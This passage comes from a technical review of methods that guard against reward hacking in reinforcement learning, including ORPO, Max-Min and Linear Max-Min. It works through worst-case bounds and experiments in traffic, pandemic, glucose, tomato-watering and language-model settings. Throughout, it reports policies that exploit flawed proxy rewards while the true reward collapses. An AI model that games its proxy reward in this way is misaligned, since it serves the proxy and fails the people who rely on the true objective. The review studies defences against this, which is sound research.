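Suppose the program can produce any of the four outcomes, and we train it to maximize the worst-case rewards in the table. It will always choose $(+,+)$, which is worth 1.65. But this new policy has a new worst-case reward, in which the first two values are swapped, so $(+,+)$ is worth −0.05 and $(+,-)$ is worth 1.65. The designer's wishes and the evidence about them have not changed, and an estimate of those wishes should not reverse because the program behaves differently. Because the worst-case reward depends on the policy, Liu and colleagues re-estimate the density ratio in every round of their training algorithm.

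The policy with the highest guaranteed gain in this example always chooses $m=+1$ and tosses a coin for $u$. Its change in behaviour lies entirely along the proxy, so $W$ is zero and every candidate gives the same gain, 0.8, which is also the policy's true reward. (The formula would divide by zero here, because no candidate is worse than the others.) Always choosing $(+,+)$ would earn 1.4, the most any policy can earn, but its guaranteed gain is −0.05. A designer who went by the guarantee would rank this best policy below even the reference policy.

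The worst-case reward also penalizes harmless changes. In the variant with a third feature that matters to nobody, the worst-case reward, broken down by feature, gives the harmless feature a weight of −0.39 and $u$ a weight of 0.17. The true weights are 0 and 0.6. The policy changed the harmless feature more than it changed $u$, and the formula sets the weights using only the size of the change.

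The worst-case reward can be extreme at rare outcomes. In the variant where the trained policy reaches a fifth outcome 1% of the time and the reference policy reaches it 0.01% of the time, the worst-case reward there is about −52 standard deviations. The true reward at that outcome may be ordinary. Liu and colleagues warn that with such a broad set of possible rewards, a policy may become overly cautious and the worst-case rewards may be implausible. Their remedy is to allow only rewards built from a list of known features.

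### Inside the set and outside it

The bound holds whenever the true reward is in the correlation set, even if the worst-case reward is implausible. The true gain can be much larger than the guaranteed gain, but never smaller. The formula with the plus sign gives the largest possible gain. In the example, the gain lies between 0.30 and 0.98 for the trained policy, and between −0.05 and 1.65 for the policy that always chooses $(+,+)$. A designer who relies on the guaranteed gain may therefore pass up a better policy, but can see from the width of the range how much gain that could forgo.

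If the true reward is outside the set, the bound may be false, and the calculation will not show that it is. The true reward can fall outside the set in several ways.

The designer may have overstated $r$. Suppose the true reward in the example is $0.5m+0.87u$, so that its correlation with the proxy is 0.5, but the designer assumes 0.8. The trained policy then gains only 0.05, although the formula gives a minimum of 0.30. Understating $r$ also puts the true reward outside the set, but it is the safer error. Liu and colleagues describe $r$ as a setting that trades robustness against fidelity to the proxy. But if a designer picks $r$ because it trains well, the guaranteed gain is a training objective, and we can't conclude anything definite about the true reward from it.

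The policy may visit state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. In that case the true reward is still in the set, but the set has no worst member, and a guarantee computed only from the pairs the reference policy visits can be false.

The true reward may also depend on something missing from the designer's description of states and actions. Suppose the designer in the example records $m$ but has never thought of $u$. In the records, the reference policy gets $m=+1$ half the time and the trained policy gets it 90% of the time. Both $\chi^2$ and $p^2$ are then 0.64, so the change appears to lie entirely along the proxy, and the formula gives $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The actual gain is still 0.40. The correlation of 0.8 is correct, and the density ratio is exact for what the designer recorded. The error comes from assuming that each recorded outcome has a fixed true reward. When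 $m=+1$, the average true reward is 0.80 under the reference policy but only 0.53 under the trained one, because $u=-1$ is more common among the trained policy's $m=+1$ outcomes.

A more cautious $r$ protects against the first of these problems and does nothing reliable about the other two.

### Rewards within a fixed distance of the proxy

A designer could draw the set of candidate rewards differently. Research on robust decision-making often assumes that the true reward is within some distance of a known one, separately in each state. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, worked out what this assumption costs a policy. If the errors in a state's rewards, taken together as an arrow with one coordinate per action, have length at most $\alpha$, the worst case lowers the expected reward in that state by

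$$\alpha\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. A policy that always takes the same action loses $\alpha$, and one that picks evenly among four actions loses half as much. The worst-case reward is lowest for the actions that the policy takes most often, so the penalty favours spreading the risk.

This set needs no reference policy, and the possible loss stays finite even in states that nobody has visited. The worst case is also quick to compute. On a five-by-five grid with uncertain rewards and dynamics, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds using penalties of this kind, compared with 54.8 seconds when they solved for the worst case at every step. But someone has to supply $\alpha$, and Laidlaw and colleagues dropped this approach because no reasonable value of $\alpha$ covers the cars stopped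 on the ramp.

The two sets also differ in whether they link errors across states. If each state has its own distance limit, the rewards in all states can be at their worst simultaneously. The correlation set limits the total variance across all behaviour, so a very low reward in one state restricts how low rewards can be elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that this coupling makes the worst case less conservative.

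Derman and colleagues also found the sets of allowed rewards that correspond to penalties already in common use. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which developers use to keep a chatbot close to its earlier version. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each action than the earlier version did. In the corresponding worst case, the reward of an action falls by exactly the logarithm for that action, for example by 0.69 if the policy takes the action twice as often as before. This set of allowed rewards changes with the policy, so it cannot represent a fixed belief about the true reward. The correlation set can, because whether a reward belongs to it depends only on the reference policy, and a change in the policy being trained changes only which member is the worst.

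### Rewards within an angle of the proxy

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) assume that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They measure this angle after removing differences between the rewards that cannot affect how policies rank. It resembles $\beta$, the angle whose cosine is $r$, except that it weights every state-action pair equally, whether or not a policy visits it.

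Their main result is a rule for when to stop training. If $\theta$ and the angle between the proxy and the step from one policy to the next add up to no more than 90°, the step cannot lower the return under any candidate reward. If they add up to more, it lowers the return under at least one. This is the same condition as for a positive guaranteed gain, in a different geometry. With $\theta=30°$, each step has to gain at least half as much proxy reward per unit of distance as a step straight along the proxy would.

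Stopping early cannot help a policy that only moves in one direction, but in actual training the direction changes. At first, training can move straight along the proxy. Eventually it reaches the edge of what is possible, for example when the probability of some action falls to zero, and must turn to follow that edge. Karwowski and colleagues show that if training always takes the steepest available path, each turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. Their rule is to stop once the angle between the direction of training and the proxy is too wide.

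In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues on small grids, trees and random environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. They explain the loss by noting that, just past the stopping point, almost always only one candidate reward would decline, while most of the others would keep rising.

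Their worst-case objective for comparing policies outright is the occupancy measure's component along the proxy minus $\tan\theta$ times its component perpendicular to the proxy. The guaranteed gain has the same form, $r\left(p-\tan\beta\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}\right)$, but it measures the change from a reference policy and weights each state-action pair by how often that policy visits it.

An angle that covers all state-action pairs equally limits the reward at unvisited ones, which the correlation cannot do. But the designer then has to know how well the proxy agrees with the true reward on behaviour that nobody has observed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the accuracy of a reward-learning method. Their guarantee, like the correlation-based one, holds only if the true reward lies inside the assumed set. They warn that if the true angle is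 larger than assumed, the result can be as bad as training with no safeguard.

### Worst-case regret

All of these methods judge a policy by its return under the least favourable reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this causes the excess caution. They instead minimise the largest possible *regret*, which is the return of the best policy under a candidate reward minus the return of the chosen policy under the same reward. A candidate that is bad for every policy lowers every policy's worst-case return, but it causes little regret because no policy could have done much better.

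The candidate rewards score a language model's answers. For a given prompt, the true scores may differ from the proxy's by a total of at most $\delta$ across all possible answers. The worst case for a policy's return lowers the score of the most likely answer by $\delta$ and leaves the other scores unchanged. The worst case for regret raises the score of a single answer that the proxy already rates highly and the policy gives too rarely.

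Two answers are enough to show the difference. Let the proxy score them 1 and 0, and let $\delta=2$.

| How often the policy gives the first answer | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

The policy that maximizes worst-case return chooses between the two answers by coin toss, as if the proxy had scored them equally. Minimizing regret also leads to a hedge, but one that still uses the proxy's ranking, giving the first answer three times in four.

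Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the answers to a prompt correctly, even with the wrong scores, the policy chosen by regret earns at least as much true reward as the one chosen by worst-case return. This is a weaker argument for regret than it may seem, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top answer is better still, and neither way of hedging is needed. They also argue more generally that a guarantee about returns has to allow for error on every poorly covered answer the policy gives, whereas a guarantee about regret only has to allow for error where the policy differs from its plausible competitors.

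Wang and colleagues tested both criteria on a language model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model as the proxy and a larger one to judge the results. At its best point in training, the regret method had improved the judge's score by 1.43. Ordinary training on the proxy with the same algorithm (GRPO) reached 1.27, and the worst-case-return method did worse than ordinary training, reaching 0.79. Part of the regret method's advantage came from features other than its criterion. The version that scored 1.43 allows for more error as the model drifts from its starting point and spreads its correction over several answers. A simpler version, which corrects one sampled answer at a time, reached 1.17. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial $\delta$ and tune the method, and a designer without access to the true reward would need a substitute.

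Their criticism applies only partly to the guaranteed gain, which is already a comparison. All candidates in the correlation set have the same mean under the reference policy, so none of them can lower the reward of everything at once. The fallback policy also differs. As $\delta$ grows, both criteria that Wang and colleagues compare lead towards a policy that gives every possible answer equally often, and for a language model most possible answers are gibberish. With a correlation set, a designer who finds no positive guarantee keeps the reference policy.

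Applying the regret criterion to the correlation set does not change the chosen policy in the four-outcome example. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret still chooses $m=+1$ and tosses a coin for $u$. The proxy contains no information about $u$, so the regret criterion has no basis for ranking its values.

In the three-outcome environment with a correlation of 0.5, worst-case return and worst-case regret favour different policies. Only the true reward and its rival fit the correlation, and no change of policy increases return under both. Worst-case return therefore favours keeping the reference policy's coin toss between $a$ and $b$, which has a worst-case regret of 0.82 standard deviations. Choosing $a$ two times in three reduces that regret to 0.54. Compared with the reference policy, it gains 0.27 under the true reward but loses 0.14 under the rival. The regret criterion is less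 cautious because it allows a return below the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking.

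## What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising departures from the reference policy's behaviour prevents reward hacking, provided that someone who can see the true reward sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used the same five environments to train policies against the worst-case reward. In most environments, the worst case was far less bad than under the earlier method, but no trained policy had a guaranteed gain above zero.

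### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy reward minus a coefficient $\lambda$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They compared it with a version that uses KL divergence in place of $\chi^2$, and with penalties on action probabilities. An action penalty measures how differently two policies act in a given state, regardless of how often they reach it, whereas an occupancy penalty compares where they spend their time.

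For each penalty type and each of several values of $\lambda$, they trained five policies from different random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best $\lambda$. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better everywhere.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
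| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action penalty, $\chi^2$ | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State-action occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as action |
| State-action occupancy penalty, $\chi^2$ | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as action |
| State-only occupancy penalty, $\chi^2$ | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | same as action |
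| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not trained |

Without a penalty, the true reward collapsed in every environment. With a $\chi^2$ penalty on state-action occupancy, the true reward exceeded the reference policy's in all four environments where occupancy and action penalties differ. In traffic and glucose, the penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it closed only 11%. In tomato watering, the penalized policy earned more true reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so the latter is a useful comparison but not an upper bound.

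Action penalties achieved almost nothing in the pandemic and glucose environments. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. In traffic, action penalties did nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty and much better than the state-only one. Occupancy penalties therefore consistently outperform action penalties only when they cover both states and actions.

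A chatbot that answers single prompts makes one decision per run, so the two kinds of penalty coincide there. The $\chi^2$ penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty that developers normally use, and it was more reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. Models trained with the $\chi^2$ penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons across the five seeds. With the KL penalty, the range was 12% to 54% because the model hacked the reward in one of the five runs.

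### How much the strength of the penalty matters

A designer cannot pick the best $\lambda$ in this way, because that requires the true reward. In each of the four environments other than the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths of the $\chi^2$ penalty. Policies trained with the state-action occupancy penalty beat the reference policy in 17 of those 28 cases, and policies trained with the action penalty did so in 7. The occupancy penalty therefore works at more strengths, but a designer who guessed could still easily choose one that fails to beat the reference policy.

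Guessing $\lambda$ too low is more dangerous than guessing it too high. In the traffic experiment, the score was −1.15 at $\lambda=0.00004$ but −54.35 at $\lambda=0.00001$. At $\lambda=0.00002$, the median was only slightly worse, at −1.35, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was 30, so at least one run must have hacked the reward.

Maximizing the lower bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved amounts to setting the penalty strength at $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy, where $r$ is the correlation. In traffic, glucose and tomato watering, the best strength was 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. In the pandemic simulator it was 0.02, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9998. These penalties are much weaker than the theorem gives for an ordinary proxy.

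For a designer who assumed a correlation of 0.5, the recommended penalty strength is 0.87 standard deviations, and the closest strength tested was 1. At that setting the policy clearly beat the reference in traffic and tomato watering and barely beat it in the pandemic simulator. In the glucose simulator it scored −113.3, far below the reference policy's −72.6. The glucose result is odd, since a strong penalty should at worst keep the policy where it started. One plausible reason is that a strong penalty makes training depend mostly on the estimated density ratio, including its errors.

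To keep those errors from disrupting training, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty at any single state-action pair and discard the most extreme 1% at each end when they estimate $\chi^2$. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results, but training crashed without a cap. Both steps reduce the influence of the pairs that matter most to the bound, those with the largest density ratios.

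### Training against the worst-case reward

Liu and colleagues call their method Max-Min. It picks the policy with the highest guaranteed gain for an assumed correlation $r$. They compared it with ORPO and with a version of ORPO, marked ORPO\*, in which they trained the neural network that estimates the density ratio much longer. These are the true rewards, with glucose again in thousands:

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min |
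|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not run | 16.32 |

The traffic scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the reference policy earned −1004 here and −2280 in the runs by Laidlaw and colleagues. ORPO earned the most true reward in traffic, tomato watering and the language-model task, while Max-Min was slightly ahead in glucose. In the pandemic simulator, ORPO reward hacked, earning less true reward than the reference policy, but Max-Min did not.

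For the language model, Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble, a common defence in which several reward models score each answer and the policy trains on their average. They used five reward models with 70 million parameters each, trained from different seeds. The resulting policy had the highest proxy reward of any method, but its true reward was only 16.12, slightly above the reference model's 15.97.

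The worst-case results favour Max-Min. The next table gives each policy's return under its own worst-case reward, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy.

| Environment | Assumed $r$ | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
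| Tomato | 0.4 | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 0 | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that their methods "consistently outperform ORPO in worst-case returns". This is correct for ORPO as originally published, but each method had an advantage on the measure where it did best. The researchers chose Max-Min's $r$ mainly by looking at worst-case returns, whereas the recommended settings for ORPO come from a search that used the true reward.

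### The new objective and the better density estimate

Max-Min differs from ORPO in its objective and in how well it estimates the density ratio. ORPO\* has Max-Min's better estimate but ORPO's objective, so comparing it with the other two methods shows how much of the improvement comes from each difference.

The estimating network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and the researchers calculate the density ratio from its output. In the original ORPO code, Liu and colleagues found that its loss in traffic stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, close to the $2\ln 2$, or 1.39, of a network that cannot tell the two policies apart. When they increased the discriminator's training from 5 passes over the data per round to 200, the loss fell below 0.2. The problem may not affect every environment, since Laidlaw and colleagues had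 compared the network's output with the exact ratio for glucose and found a good match. The extra training raised the running time from 5 hours to 10 in traffic and from 7 to 37 in glucose.

In the traffic task, the better estimate reduced the worst-case loss by about a third, and the new objective then reduced it by a factor of 50. In the pandemic simulator, almost all of the improvement came from the new objective. In the glucose task, the better estimate reduced the loss by a factor of about three, and the new objective reduced it by a factor of about five. The language-model task needs no discriminator, because the models' own probabilities give the density ratio, so better training of that network cannot explain any of the difference there. In tomato watering, ORPO\* did better than Max-Min, so the new objective did not improve the worst-case result and may have made it worse.

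Better estimation lowered ORPO's true reward considerably in traffic and tomato watering, but it stopped the reward hacking in the pandemic simulator. Max-Min's new objective recovered part of the losses. Max-Min earned at least as much true reward as ORPO\* in all four environments, although the differences in pandemic and glucose are well within the noise. When Max-Min earns less than ORPO, the more accurate penalty is therefore a likelier cause than the new objective.

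The factor of 50 in traffic also depends on finding the right $r$, not just on the new objective. Liu and colleagues trained another Max-Min policy with $r=0.5$ and evaluated it under the worst case for $r=0.3$. Its return was −19,500, practically the same as ORPO's.

### Every trained policy did worse than zero

The reference policy scores exactly 0 on the worst-case scale. All the trained policies in the table score below that, and so does the variant of Max-Min that assumes known features when it is evaluated under the same unrestricted worst case. The comparison with ORPO shows only that Max-Min policies have smaller worst-case losses than ORPO policies. The calculation does not guarantee that any Max-Min policy improves on the reference policy.

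Training also failed to find the policy with the highest guaranteed gain. That gain cannot be negative, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and guarantees a gain of 0. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose experiments, Liu and colleagues started training from a copy of the reference policy, and the guaranteed gain fell from 0 to −268, −63 and −1.7 respectively, even though training was supposed to maximize it.

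Errors in the density ratio are again a likely reason. The penalty depends heavily on state-action pairs where the ratio is very large, and a batch of training data may contain few or none of them. The policy can then move towards such pairs without the estimate of $\chi^2$ rising accordingly.

The true reward still went up in all five environments. A designer who required a guaranteed gain above zero before replacing the reference policy would have rejected all of these policies and missed these improvements. Accepting them would have meant relying on something other than the bound, such as the hope that the true reward is far from the worst case.

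### Behaviour that the worst-case figures leave out

The worst case has no lower limit at state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so Liu and colleagues exclude these pairs from the worst-case return and report their frequency separately. In the traffic experiment, these pairs made up 0.038% of ORPO's behaviour, 0.018% of ORPO\*'s and none of Max-Min's. The worst-case returns do not include this advantage of Max-Min.

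In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, the researchers counted a pair as unvisited when the discriminator's output became infinite. They found no such pairs in pandemic or glucose, but warn that the network may have missed them. It probably did in the pandemic simulator. The reference policy there averaged −12.01 on both the proxy and the true reward, which differ only by the political cost, so that policy incurred almost no political cost. ORPO's policy gained 1.75 standard deviations of proxy reward and lost 1.04 of true reward, so it must have incurred a substantial political cost by doing things the reference policy rarely or never did.

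In tomato watering, where visits can be counted directly, ORPO\* spent 0.0031% of its time in unvisited pairs and Max-Min spent 0.0010%. Liu and colleagues suggest assigning these pairs the lowest feasible reward, and argue that Max-Min is more robust because it visits fewer of them. For that to outweigh ORPO\*'s lead of 0.28 on the visited pairs, the lowest feasible reward would have to be about 13,500 standard deviations below the mean. The true reward counts watered tomatoes, so it can't fall anywhere near that low, and ORPO\* remains ahead.

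### Worst-case figures that do not fit together

Some of the worst-case figures are inconsistent with each other. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gain under any reward, whatever its correlation with the proxy, to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. For the language model trained with Max-Min, Liu and colleagues report a proxy gain of 0.84 and a worst-case return of −0.10 at $r=0.4$. With these values, the formula for the guaranteed gain gives $\sqrt{\chi^2}=0.97$. The reported gain in true reward is 5.38 standard deviations, more than five times this limit.

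The standard deviation may be the problem. The true reward rose from 15.97 to 16.32, so a gain of 5.38 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of only 0.065. On that scale, the collapse that Laidlaw and colleagues saw without a penalty would be about 110 standard deviations. The estimate of $\chi^2$ could also be too low, since it comes from eight sampled answers per prompt and can miss rare answers with large density ratios, which can dominate the true value.

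A similar problem appears when the researchers evaluate one policy at several correlations. The proxy gain $p$ and the divergence are properties of the policy, so only $r$ should change in the formula. For the Max-Min policy in traffic, the reported proxy gain of 3.63 and worst case of −268 at $r=0.3$ imply worst cases of −281 at $r=0.1$ and −120 at $r=0.9$, but the reported values are −2,795 and −22. Estimating the density ratio again for each evaluation could produce such differences, but then the estimates would vary by a factor of about ten for the same policy.

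Two of ORPO's worst-case returns in traffic are also printed as positive, 1,200 at $r=0.1$ and 46,200 at $r=0.2$. The guaranteed gain cannot exceed $r$ times the proxy gain, and the proxy gain was below 4 for every traffic policy in the main comparison, so both numbers are almost certainly missing a minus sign.

The large differences between methods in traffic and pandemic are probably real despite errors of this size, but the small differences in tomato watering and the language-model task may not be. None of the worst-case values is precise enough to use as a guarantee.

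### Sensitivity to the assumed correlation

Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four environments. It earned more true reward than the reference policy in 13 of the 36 cases.

| Environment | Values of $r$ that beat the reference policy | Count | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3, 0.4 | 2 of 9 | 0.3 |
| Pandemic | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 of 9 | 0.7 |
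| Glucose | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 of 9 | 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0.2 to 0.6 | 5 of 9 | 0.4 |

No single value worked everywhere. In traffic, raising the value from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced the true reward from −733 to −1034, just below the reference policy's reward, and at 0.6 the true reward was −1323.

The failures at low values of $r$ are the most surprising. When $r$ is low, the proxy carries little information, so the best policy should stay close to the reference policy and earn about the same true reward. At $r=0.1$, Max-Min instead earned −1428 in traffic, against −1004 for the reference policy, and −169,300 in glucose, against −79,700. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low $r$ to excessive caution, but an overly cautious policy would not have moved so far from where it started. More likely, training failed to hold the policy in place, as in the glucose runs with a strong ORPO penalty.

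The researchers ran ORPO on the same grid by converting each $r$ into the recommended penalty strength. ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 cases (seven in traffic, two in pandemic, six in glucose and none in tomato watering). This was only a partial test of ORPO, because the converted strengths range only from 0.44 to 0.99 standard deviations of the proxy, while the best strengths found earlier were 0.2 or less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ORPO would need a wider search.

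The narrow range cannot explain the tomato results, however, because Laidlaw and colleagues had obtained true rewards of 8.61 and 7.99 with ORPO at two strengths within the same range, while here ORPO stayed below 1 at every setting. Something else must differ between the two sets of runs, and until someone identifies the difference, the tomato results on this grid are weak evidence against ORPO.

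Max-Min did better in a separate tomato-watering test. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the proxy to create 20 alternative rewards with a required correlation, then averaged each policy's return over them. Max-Min had the highest average at every correlation they tried, and ORPO\* did worse than ORPO. But random noise seldom resembles the worst case, and the researchers changed the reward only at state-action pairs that the reference policy had visited. The test therefore measures how a policy does under typical errors in the proxy rather than under errors that optimization would exploit.

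### How to choose the correlation

The stated rule was to train a policy with each $r$ and keep the one with the best worst-case return. This rule doesn't need the true reward, but it is biased toward higher $r$ if each policy's return is computed at its own $r$. A higher $r$ allows fewer harmful rewards, so the same policy gets a better worst-case return just because the designer assumed a better proxy.

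In practice, the rule picked the value with the highest true reward in the pandemic simulator and came close to doing so in traffic. In glucose, it chose 0.9, which had a true reward of −48,200, but 0.8 had a higher true reward of −33,300.

In tomato watering, the researchers used $r=0.4$, which had a worst-case return of −1.37, although $r=0.2$ had the best published worst-case return, at −0.72. The policy trained with 0.4 visited far fewer unfamiliar pairs, and it would have the better worst-case return if those pairs could lower the reward by more than about 300 standard deviations. It also had the highest true reward of the nine policies.

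Liu and colleagues suggest that designers who don't know $r$ start with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4. They base this advice on the traffic and tomato-watering experiments. In the pandemic simulator, the same values led to a true reward of about −19, compared with −12 for the reference policy. The results in the glucose experiment were also much worse than the reference policy's.

The other proposals are untested. One is to estimate $r$ from scored examples and allow every correlation within the confidence interval, instead of using only its lower end. This would have failed in the pandemic simulator, where the reference policy incurred almost no political cost, so the two rewards matched on its behaviour and the estimate would have been close to 1. With $r=1$, the guaranteed gain equals the proxy gain, so ORPO's policy would have appeared certain to improve on the reference policy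 when it was actually worse.

The remaining proposal treats $r$ as unknown and minimizes regret. For each possible $r$, a policy's regret is the highest guaranteed gain any policy could have minus that policy's own guaranteed gain. The designer picks the policy whose largest regret over all values of $r$ is smallest. Such a policy would not depend on one lucky setting, as the traffic policy did. But the calculation needs a good solution for many values of $r$, and the experiments did not reliably find one for any. Liu and colleagues name estimating the occupancy measure as the main obstacle.

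### Later tests

If a hacking policy earns more proxy reward than the policy that is best for the true reward, and is no further from the reference policy, no penalty strength can work. Training then favours the hack under a weak penalty and staying near the reference policy under a strong one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, note that keeping a policy near a trusted reference often lowers performance, and they propose a method that needs no reference policy. Whenever a reward differs from what the program expected, the method forecasts the results of training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it would lower the return by the program's current estimate. In four small gridworlds, including a version of tomato watering, and three simulated robot tasks, the method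 did about as well as training on the true reward, though it needs some initial data without hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests a different approach, correcting the proxy itself, on the same traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and a harder arrangement of the tomato grid. Neither work repeats the comparison between ORPO and Max-Min. The evidence on language models is limited to a policy with 1.4 billion parameters that answers single prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to diverge once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools, but they did not test this.

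## Restricting the worst case to known features

Because the correlation set includes many rewards that no designer would have, Liu and colleagues propose a second method, Linear Max-Min, which considers only weighted sums of features on a list. It produced the only positive guarantees in their experiments. But these guarantees depend on the list being complete, and the list was incomplete in both environments where they tested the method.

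### Weighted sums of listed features

A feature here is a quantity that the designer can compute for every state-action pair. In the traffic task, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and headway (the distance to the car in front). Linear Max-Min assumes that the true reward has the form

$$R(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_K\phi_K(s,a),$$

where the $\phi_i$ are the *known features* and the weights $\theta_i$ are unknown. The constraints on the mean, the variance and the correlation $r$ still apply. Liu and colleagues add that no weight may be negative, so the designer has to know in which direction each feature is good, but not how much it matters.

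In the four-outcome example, suppose the designer lists both $m$ and $u$. Only two weighted sums, $0.8m+0.6u$ and $0.8m-0.6u$, have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy $m$. The trained policy gains 0.40 under the first and 0.88 under the second, so its guaranteed gain rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Requiring non-negative weights removes the second candidate and leaves only the true reward. The policy that always chooses $(+,+)$ is then guaranteed a gain of 1.4, compared with −0.05 in the full correlation set.

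Two features with mean zero under the reference policy always leave at most two candidates. In the plane of their weighted sums, a reward at a fixed angle to the proxy can only lie on one side of it or the other. Three such features leave a circle of candidates, and each further feature adds a dimension. If the proxy is itself a weighted sum of the features, the guaranteed gain without the sign constraint is

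$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2-p^2}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $\chi^2$ replaced by $D^2$. To compute $D^2$, rescale the features to be uncorrelated with variance 1, then take the squared length of the change in their averages. In the example, $m$ rises by 0.8 and $u$ falls by 0.4, so $D^2$ is 0.80 instead of 0.96. A change in behaviour that leaves the average of every listed feature unchanged no longer lowers the guarantee.

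That is an advantage if the list is complete. Suppose the designer instead lists $m$ and the harmless third feature but forgets $u$. The trained policy raised the third feature's average from 0 to 0.9. The only candidate with non-negative weights is 0.8 times $m$ plus 0.6 times the harmless feature, so the method guarantees a gain of $0.64+0.54=1.18$, although the actual gain is 0.40. For the same policy, the full correlation set gave a pessimistic but valid lower bound of −0.19.

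Pan and colleagues call a proxy *misweighted* if it has the right features with the wrong weights, and *ontological* if it uses different features to capture the same goal. Linear Max-Min covers only misweighting. In their nine cases, one of the four misweighted proxies led to a drop in true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones. The traffic proxy (speed instead of commute time) and the pandemic proxy (no political cost) are both ontological.

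Listing the right individual features may not be enough either. Political cost depends on the combination of restrictions and visible infections, so no weighted sum of the two can represent it. The designer would have to list the combination as a separate feature.

### Computing the worst-case weights

Features usually vary together, which makes it hard to solve for one weight at a time. Liu and colleagues remove this dependence by *whitening* the features. Let $Q$ be the matrix of average products of each pair of features under the reference policy. Multiplying the features by $Q^{-1/2}$ gives new features $\tilde\phi_i$, each with a mean square of 1, and the average product of any two different features is 0. A reward with weights $\theta$ on the original features has weights $\tilde\theta=Q^{1/2}\theta$ on the new ones, and the variance constraint becomes that the squares of the new weights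 add up to 1.

The constraints enter through Lagrange multipliers: $\lambda_1$ for the correlation, $\lambda_2$ for the mean and $\lambda_3$, which is negative, for the variance. For fixed multipliers, the minimum for each weight is

$$\tilde\theta_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c_i}{2\lambda_3}\right),\qquad c_i=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde\phi_i]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}[\tilde Z\tilde\phi_i]-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}[\tilde\phi_i].$$

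A feature gets a positive weight only if $c_i$ is negative, which happens when the policy supplies too little of it. (Liu and colleagues print the fraction with an extra minus sign in their main text, which would put the weight on features the policy supplies in plenty. Their algorithm has the correct sign.) A numerical root-finder adjusts the multipliers until the constraints hold. The training algorithm then updates the policy to earn more of the resulting reward, and the next round recomputes the weights.

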